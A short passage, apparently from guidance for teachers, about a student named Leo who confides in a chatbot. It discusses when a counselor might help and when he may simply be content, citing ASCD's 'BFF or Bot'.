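Leo may also say that the chatbot understands him better than his friends do. ASCD's *BFF or Bot* advises talking with such a student about AI's psychological effect on him, not only about AI in the classroom. Leo could have plenty of friends and still feel that his worries would burden them. Finding him more friends wouldn't change that, but a counselor might help him confide something small to a friend he already has.

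Leo may also be fine. He may be writing a dragon story that he reads to his friends on the bus, or he may want twenty quiet minutes after a noisy morning. If he sees friends after school and is content, the teacher can leave him on his bench and ask about the story.
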